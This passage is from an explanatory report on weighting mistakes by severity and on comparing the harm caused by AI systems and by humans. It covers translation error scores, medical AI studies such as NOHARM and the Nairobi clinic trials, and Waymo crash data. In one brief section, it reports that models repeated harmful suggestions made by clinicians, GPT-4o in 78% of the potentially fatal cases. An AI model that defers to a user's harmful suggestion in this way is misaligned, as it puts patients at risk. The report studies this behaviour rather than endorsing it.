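| Strong | 37.2% | 6.58 | 2.45 |

The mistakes became milder but also more common, so expected harm rose. On 1,010 species, a weak emphasis on severity cut expected harm slightly, from 1.07 with standard training to 1.03, at the same error rate. The researchers recommend reading the height as a logarithmic scale, because the number of categories in a group grows exponentially with its height. Weights that also grew exponentially with height could reverse the result on ImageNet.

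Distance in a hierarchy is a poor measure of harm. Bertinetto and colleagues point out that for a self-driving car, mistaking a person for a tree is much worse than mistaking a lamppost for a tree. But WordNet classes people and trees as organisms and lampposts as artefacts, so its distances would make the lamppost mistake the more severe one. The distance is also the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish a missed cancer from a false alarm.

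It may also be hard to train a model on severity weights that are unrelated to how things look. When the researchers shuffled the species hierarchy at random and trained networks on it, the networks' severity scores were much worse than with the real hierarchy.

### Major and minor translation errors

In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues asked professional translators to highlight up to five errors in each short segment of translated news. The researchers weighted a major error 5, a minor error 1, and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyse counted 25, and a mark that only recorded the translator's taste counted 0.

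The researchers fixed the weight of a minor error at 1, tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors, and resampled the data to see how stable the ranking of translation systems was. They chose 5 for major errors because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart. This weight does not measure how much worse readers find a major error than a minor one.

Close comparisons can depend on the weight given to major errors. In translation from English to German, eTranslation scored slightly better than Tencent Translation (2.33 against 2.35 error points per segment), with fewer minor errors but more major ones. The published scores imply that the two systems would tie if major errors had a weight of about 10, which is also the weight recommended in the general standard that Freitag and colleagues adapted. Because the scores are rounded, the true weight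 at which they tie could be anywhere from 6 to 18.

*Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) compared four sets of weights for minor, major and critical errors. The standard's weights of 1, 5 and 10 gave the most stable rankings, but their stability score, a rank correlation, was only 0.27. The other three sets scored about 0.05.

### Harm to patients

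Hospitals grade mistakes by what happened to the patient. WHO's *Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009) has five degrees of harm: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. In a test on written cases, no patient is affected, so raters have to judge potential harm, meaning what could happen if someone followed the advice. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) cites an older scale for medication errors that works this way. The paper's own scale has four levels, from acceptable to a major deviation from guidelines.

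These scales rank mistakes by severity but don't supply weights. Averaging the levels, with mild as 1 and severe as 3, treats a severe mistake as three times as bad as a mild one. In the example above, that weighting would put the model ahead. Bergamaschi and colleagues avoid choosing weights by reporting the share of answers at each level, so readers can apply their own.

The formula needs a separate rate for each severity level because a model can make severe mistakes at a different rate from mild ones. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) had clinicians sort harmful suggestions into WHO's levels, then measured how often models repeated a suggestion after a clinician made it. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 59.3% of the mildly harmful suggestions but 25.9% of those that could cause death. Multiplying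 its average rate by the average severity would overstate the harm.

Studies also differ in how they combine raters' opinions. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice, a mistake counts as severe only if all the raters agree, and otherwise drops one level. Other researchers take the median rating. If two raters choose "severe" and one chooses "moderate", the mistake counts as moderate under the first rule and severe under the second, so the shares of severe mistakes aren't comparable between studies that use different rules.

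### Whose weights?

Weighting mistakes by severity requires value judgements. A patient may care far more about a missed diagnosis than an unnecessary test, while a hospital that pays for the tests may see less difference. Accuracy also involves a value judgement, because it gives every mistake the same weight, which few people would defend in medicine.

A break-even weight lets readers judge for themselves how much worse a severe mistake is. If the break-even weight were 1.2 or 500, most people would agree on the ranking even if they disagreed about the exact weights, but at 4.3 they might not. Someone still has to decide which mistakes are severe.

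### Raters disagree most about harm

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, replayed 300 patient cases and asked AI systems for a decision at each step, giving them only the evidence available by then. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored the potential harm of every decision from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), and decisions that scored 2 or more counted as potentially unsafe. Three annotators with clinical backgrounds also scored a sample of 1,372 decisions, and senior physicians settled the large disagreements.

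The table shows how well the automated judge agreed with the final human ratings on yes-or-no questions, measured by Cohen's κ. It also shows how well the annotators agreed with each other on the full scales, measured by Krippendorff's α, a similar statistic that allows for more than two raters.

| What they rated | Judge and clinicians (κ) | Annotators with each other (α) |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis | 0.54 | 0.63 |
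| Clinical validity of a decision | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Potential harm of a decision | 0.21 | 0.23 |

The judge rated 50.0% of the decisions potentially unsafe, while the clinicians rated 23.5% that way. These figures imply that the judge and the clinicians agreed on about 60% of decisions, and that the clinicians thought about two thirds of the decisions the judge flagged were safe enough. Because the two rates are so different, κ couldn't have been higher than 0.47. A stronger judge might do better, but human ratings vary so much that even a perfect one would struggle to match them. In a pilot with 50 mistakes, the ten annotators' agreement on which were potentially unsafe was only 0.16.

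Agreement on severity was also low in other comparisons. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), two automated judges rated the same 1,500 answers about eye disease. Their agreement (κ) was 0.856 on accuracy but 0.369 on the severity of harm. *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* reports agreement of 0.21 among Korean nurses who rated patient harm on a standard scale.

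κ can also be low simply because harm is rare, even if raters seldom disagree. *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England* found that doctors agreed on whether avoidable harm had occurred in 92.9% of 3,447 cases, but κ was only 0.12.

Freitag and colleagues found that individual translators' totals differed from the average by up to 20% or 30%, and they recommend using the same raters for every system. But a harsh rater can still distort a comparison when scoring both sides. Suppose a rater in the 1,000-case example wrongly calls a quarter of all minor mistakes severe. The person then appears to make 16.5 severe mistakes and the model 16, and the model also has fewer minor ones. The model would seem to do less harm whatever weight severe mistakes were given, although it actually makes four times as many of them. An overcautious judge like the one in the audit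 could hide a real difference in this way.

More specific scales improve agreement between raters a little. *Prospective assessment of inter-rater reliability of a neonatal adverse event severity scale* compared a general scale with one written for newborn babies, which the raters had also been trained to use. Agreement, measured by a correlation between raters, was 0.66 with the general scale and 0.69 with the newborn scale, and reached 0.80 for conditions that had their own table of examples. Freitag and colleagues instead removed the "critical" level from their scale because they expected the line between critical and major errors to be too subjective.

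Sending only the hard cases to an expert also works fairly well. Chen and colleagues referred 23% of decisions to a senior physician, mostly because the annotators' harm scores were at least two levels apart. When senior physicians checked a random tenth of the rest, they changed whether a decision counted as unacceptable or potentially unsafe in only 2% of cases.

### Rare mistakes need many cases

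The ranking in the 1,000-case example depends on ten severe mistakes, split 8 to 2. If the person and the model were equally likely to make a severe mistake, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time. If the split had been 6 to 4, the break-even weight would have been 13 instead of 4.3.

A high weight makes this worse, because it multiplies the chance variation in the rarest mistakes. At a weight of 10, the model does 34 points more harm than the person, but the standard error of that difference is about 33.

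To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 2 and 8 severe mistakes per 1,000 cases, a study would need about 2,200 cases for each side. If the true rates were 2 and 4 per 1,000, it would need about 12,000. Even if a study finds no severe mistakes in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For example, after 300 cases without a severe mistake, the true rate could still be one in 100.

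Having people rate thousands of cases is expensive, but they can concentrate on the ones most likely to matter. Chen and colleagues used the automated judge to sort cases, sampled more heavily from those it flagged, and then corrected for this in the totals. For example, if the judge flags 500 of 1,000 cases, clinicians could rate 100 of the flagged cases and 50 of the others. Each flagged case they rate then counts as 5 cases, and each of the others counts as 10. Clinicians still need to rate some unflagged cases to find severe mistakes that the judge missed.

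### Omissions

A mistake of commission is doing something that should not have been done, and a mistake of omission is leaving out something that should have been done. Omissions are easy to miss because raters look for errors in what the answer contains. For translation, *Error Span Annotation* (2024) addresses this by adding a placeholder word to the translated text, which raters mark when part of the original is missing.

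Failing to count omissions would seriously distort a comparison in medicine. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in *First, do NOHARM*. In Chen and colleagues' hospital cases, the most common type of failure was not recommending an urgent action, at 42%, compared with 15% for settling on a diagnosis too early. Scoring only the final diagnosis would also miss most of these failures. Among the hospital cases in which an AI system reached an acceptable final diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one potentially unsafe decision along the way.

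To count omissions, researchers need a list of what should have been done. In *First, do NOHARM*, raters judge each possible action twice, once for the harm of taking it and once for the harm of not taking it. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions separately, on a scale from 0 to 4, so that a model can't look safe just by refusing to help.

Researchers also need a rule for when an omission counts. If a patient needs a test on the first day and a model doesn't mention it on any of four days, that could be one mistake or four. Chen and colleagues count an omission only if the action was due at that point or the model explicitly rejected it, so failing to mention the same test on later days doesn't add more mistakes.

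## Whose mistakes do more harm?

On a test of written medical cases, the best language models have scored better than general physicians on a measure that weights mistakes by severity. Driverless taxis have fewer crashes than human drivers at every level of injury, and the gap is widest for the worst crashes. But in real clinics, AI advice improved clinicians' decisions and had no measurable effect on patients' health. Crash statistics count people who were hurt, while most of the medical studies rely on raters who judge what might have happened.

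### What counts as harm in NOHARM

*First, do NOHARM*, a paper first posted in December 2025, uses 100 questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, ten to each of ten specialties. The researchers changed details to hide the patients' identities. Eight language models then proposed actions a doctor might take in each case, such as ordering a blood test or prescribing a drug. Merging duplicates left 4,249 possible actions.

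Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9. A 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could. Ratings of 8 and 2 mean moderate harm, 7 and 3 mean mild harm, and 4 to 6 mean the action is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. For 95.5% of the clearly right or wrong actions, the three ratings were within two points of each other. This agreement is high, but unlike κ, the percentage doesn't correct for chance.

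The models wrote their plans as ordinary text, and another language model matched each plan to the list. Its matches agreed with physicians' matches about as well as physicians agreed with one another (κ of 0.80 and 0.78, respectively).

The table shows the share of cases in which an answer included at least one severe mistake. The figures for the first version are calculated from its "number needed to harm", the average number of cases for every one with a severe mistake.

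| | First version (2025) | Later version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 8.7% | 2.9% |
| Worst model | 22.2% | 24.6% |
| Doing nothing | 28.6% | 37% |

"Doing nothing" is a reference answer that recommends no treatment or tests, so nearly all its mistakes are omissions. Every model did better, but it is a low standard. The researchers include it because many patients wait a long time for a specialist, and waiting can also do harm.

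The score for doing nothing rose from about 29% to 37% even though both versions have 100 cases and 4,249 actions. The change probably comes from the scoring, so the percentages are better for comparing models within one version than for estimating how often a model would harm real patients. The researchers also warn against treating the percentages as real-world rates.

It also matters whether you count cases or mistakes. In the first version, the two weakest models made about 40 severe mistakes over the 100 cases, compared with 29 for a doctor who only reassured the patient. By that count, the models did more potential harm.

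Omissions made up 77% of the models' severe mistakes in the first version and half of their harmful mistakes overall. But omissions also made up 64% of severe mistakes for a reference model that chose actions at random. Much of the imbalance therefore comes from the cases, which contain many actions that are dangerous to leave out. The strict scoring also often counts an action as missing when a plan implies it but doesn't state it.

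### Doctors on the same cases

In the first version, ten internal medicine physicians answered 30 of the cases. They could search the web and medical references but couldn't use AI. The best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the physicians on a severity-weighted safety score, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower. The average model scored 15.6 points higher than the physicians on including every important action.

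This gap may be smaller in practice. Doctors often don't write down steps they consider obvious, and the strict scoring would count those as omissions. The researchers also picked the best of 31 models after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate its lead. The cases are questions that general doctors had already decided to send to a specialist, so the test compares models with generalists on problems generalists find hard. It doesn't show how the models compare with the specialists who normally answer these questions.

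The later version adds a randomised study of 101 general physicians. Each answered six cases: two with conventional resources, two with a chat assistant running GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked, including commercial AI products. The order of the conditions varied between physicians because what they learned in one could affect how they did in the next.

The score combines the share of a plan's recommendations that were appropriate with the share of appropriate actions that the plan included. Mild, moderate and severe harms have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a patient needs an urgent test (severe harm if omitted), a follow-up visit (moderate) and advice on diet (mild). A plan with only the test covers 24/33, or 73%, of the weighted actions. A plan with only the visit and the advice covers 27%, although with equal weights it would cover twice as much as the first. As with the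 translation weights described earlier, the researchers chose these weights because they gave a stable ranking of models.

Physicians with AI help scored significantly higher than those with conventional resources, but many made little use of the assistant. Those who used it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left out appropriate actions it had suggested. If they had added every suggestion to their own plans, they would have scored higher than GPT-5.4 did on its own, so the doctors and the model omitted different things.

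Omissions are easier to fix than wrong diagnoses, because a doctor can merge two incomplete lists of actions. The merged list may include unnecessary or harmful actions, but here the gain from merging outweighed that drawback in the score. The score does not include financial costs or the burden on the health system.

University and government grants paid for most of this work. One lead researcher is a paid consultant for Google DeepMind and Meta, and two others have consulted for Google. The researchers acknowledge that using general-purpose models to list the actions and grade the plans could favour such models. They compared several graders to check for this, and OpenAI's models still scored highest when the grader came from Anthropic or Google.

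### AI advice in Nairobi clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health, a company in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most patients. About half of the 106 clinicians had access to AI Consult, a tool that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background as they typed. It showed a green light if it found no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but could ignore its advice.

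A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They looked for clinically meaningful errors in four parts of each visit. The error rates below are calculated from the published reductions for the main study period.

| Part of the visit | Error rate without AI | Error rate with AI | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
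| Patient's history and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

Clinicians with the AI tool were less likely to give a wrong main diagnosis, prescribe the wrong drugs, or leave out important history, tests or advice to the patient. None of the specific kinds of error that the raters recorded was more common with the tool.

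Longer notes may explain some of this improvement. The raters saw only what clinicians had written, so a question asked but not recorded would look like an omission. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. The largest improvement was in the patient's history, where fuller notes would help most. Clinicians with the tool also spent longer on each visit (a median of 16.4 minutes versus 13.0), so some of the gain may come from the extra time.

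The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error (κ between 0.22 and 0.29). Such disagreement makes a real difference harder to detect, but it doesn't favour either group as long as the raters can't tell which group a visit came from.

The tool also missed many errors. Physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits when its last response on treatment was green, compared with 68% when it was red. A green response was therefore weak evidence that the treatment was right, though a red one was a useful warning.

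The study didn't grade each error by severity. Its closest measure is the 12 safety reports that staff filed when they thought a patient had been harmed or put at risk, five from the group without the tool and seven from the group with it. One patient died in each group. AI Consult had raised red alerts in both cases, but it was running silently in the group without the tool, and it's unclear whether the clinician in the other group saw them.

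In three of the other reports, the tool failed to suggest a safer option, for example when a clinician prescribed an unsuitable drug in early pregnancy. No report described the tool's advice creating a new risk. However, staff report only the harm they notice, and 12 reports are too few to compare the groups.

A tool like this can also repeat the clinician's mistake. When Lopez and colleagues tested models with harmful suggestions from clinicians, GPT-4o repeated 78% of those that could cause death, compared with an average of 32% for the 21 model configurations tested. This result doesn't directly apply to AI Consult, which was instructed to look for problems. Running each model 20 times and keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average from 32% to 5%.

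OpenAI funded the Penda study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis, and several of its staff co-wrote the paper. The study found no significant difference in how patients felt eight days later. With the tool, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% without it, but only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

### A trial that followed the patients

A later trial of the same tool, funded by the Gates Foundation instead of OpenAI, focused on patients' health. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, it included more than 9,600 patients at 16 clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, not a significant difference. Hospital admissions and deaths were also similar. As in the earlier trial, a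 panel that didn't know who had used AI rated the notes and treatment plans better when clinicians had the tool.

WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) instead reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, also not significant. A statistical adjustment for differences between the groups might explain why the two figures point in opposite directions, but either way the trial can't show whether the tool helped or harmed patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the broadcaster that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

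The Kenyan results show that a fall in rated errors can't be taken as a fall in harm. The graded improvements may still have been worthwhile. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so even a real reduction in errors may prevent few bad outcomes.

### Driverless taxis and human drivers

The evidence about rare, serious harm is much better for driving, because companies and governments record crashes over very large distances. Most of the data on driverless cars come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities.

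| Type of event | Reduction compared with human drivers | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash serious enough to report to the police | 68% | Insurance Institute for Highway Safety |
| Crash with any injury | 81% | Insurance Institute for Highway Safety |
| Crash with a serious or fatal injury | 94% | Waymo |
| Insurance claim for property damage | 88% | Study of insurance claims |
| Insurance claim for bodily injury | 92% | Study of insurance claims |

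The first figure comes from Jang (2026), *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, and the second from Streetsblog (2026). Both sources describe research by the institute, which car insurers fund. The third figure, from Quartz (2026), covers more than 220 million miles up to March 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the claims figures, which cover 25.3 million miles. When the comparison was limited to newer cars with driver-assistance features, the reductions were slightly smaller, at 86% and 90%.

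If the human benchmarks are roughly right, Waymo's taxis have lower crash rates than human drivers at every level of severity, so they do less harm however much weight severe crashes get relative to minor ones.

Serious crashes are few, but the reduction is too large to be luck. Waymo puts the human rate at 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. Over 220 million miles, that would be about 46 crashes, and a 94% reduction leaves about three. With a count of three, the true average over that distance could plausibly be as high as nine, which would still be a reduction of about 80%. Deaths are rarer, so these numbers aren't enough to compare death rates.

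The harm to some groups of victims is also harder to assess. Waymo has reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 85% fewer that injured cyclists and 81% fewer that injured motorcyclists. Those figures imply that Waymo's cars had only about five to seven crashes of each kind, so the differences between the three percentages could easily be due to chance.

### Doubts about the driving benchmarks

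The human benchmark is uncertain because many human crashes never reach a police report, while Waymo records even minor contact. EVwire notes that Waymo adjusts the injury benchmark for this, so the result depends on an estimate of how many crashes go unreported. The benchmark also covers all drivers on surface streets in the same cities, including drunk and tired ones, but leaves out freeways. A careful, sober driver would be a harder standard to beat.

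The institute also found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog suggests that the gap between cities may partly reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police.

Another problem with comparing injury rates is that driverless taxis often travel empty. Jang found that the car was empty in 52% of driverless crashes. In the more serious crashes he compared, someone was injured in 28% of those involving a driverless car, 44% of those involving a driverless car with a passenger, and 66% of those involving human drivers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers.

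Driverless taxis have no passengers to injure when they travel empty, which reduces harm per mile. But this reduction doesn't come from better driving, and it would shrink if the taxis spent less time empty.

Jang also found that tows are a poor sign of severity, because operators send a truck for any driverless car that can't resume driving by itself, even if it's barely damaged. When he counted every tow as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes made up ten times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones, but no serious reversing crashes remained when he counted only tows of the other vehicle.

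### Which crashes driverless cars have

Waymo's peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into eleven types. According to Jang, collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most, and single-vehicle crashes that caused injuries also fell significantly.

Jang's own study compares the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate, so it can include operators that don't publish their mileage. It covers up to 576 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, about four fifths of them Waymo's, and compares them with a national sample of police-reported crashes.

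Crashes in which one vehicle turns across the path of another made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 23% and 46% of the human share, depending on the definition of a reportable crash. For single-vehicle crashes, the driverless share was 19% to 56% of the human share. Driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle from behind, while for human drivers the two are equally common.

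This last result could partly reflect a driving style that causes other people's mistakes. If driverless cars brake abruptly, more drivers will hit them from behind, and the police or the crash data may still list the other car as the one that struck. As one check, Jang looked at whether driverless cars were unusually likely to be hit while stopped and found no evidence of it. They were standing still in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human drivers. This doesn't rule out crashes caused by driverless cars braking hard while still moving.

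His study is a preprint by a single researcher. A language model sorted the crash reports into types, and it matched the official codes 74% of the time. Its errors probably don't explain why there were so few single-vehicle crashes, because it tended to put too many crashes in that category. The result for turning crashes is less certain, because it can't be checked directly against the official data.

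### Where the evidence agrees and where it is missing

Studies with and without developer funding mostly agree when they measure the same thing. Waymo has reported 82% fewer injury crashes, and the insurance institute found 81% fewer. In Kenya, the OpenAI-funded study and the Gates-funded trial both found that clinicians with AI received better ratings, and neither found a significant change in patients' health. A developer's involvement is still a reason for caution, particularly about the choice of what to measure and which people to compare with.

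In both medicine and driving, the human standard is also fairly low. The medical comparisons are with generalists answering questions they would normally refer to a specialist, or with clinical officers who have heavy workloads, and the driving comparison is with all drivers. These comparisons are sensible if the AI system would replace or assist those people, but they don't show that AI does less harm than a specialist or a careful driver.

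The medical evidence most lacks a comparison of actual harm to patients from AI and from doctors when each works without the other. NOHARM covers both AI and doctors but measures only potential harm. The Kenyan studies follow real patients, but always with a clinician in charge.

In other fields, the comparisons described earlier rarely grade mistakes by severity. Translation is the main exception. Freitag and colleagues rated human translations on their severity scale in 2021, and professional translators did clearly better than the machine systems of the time, but that result predates today's language models. In the transcription studies, leaving out "not" counted the same as leaving out "uh". METR's software tests recorded whether an attempt succeeded, so they don't distinguish a failure that a user would notice immediately from one that corrupts a company's data unnoticed.
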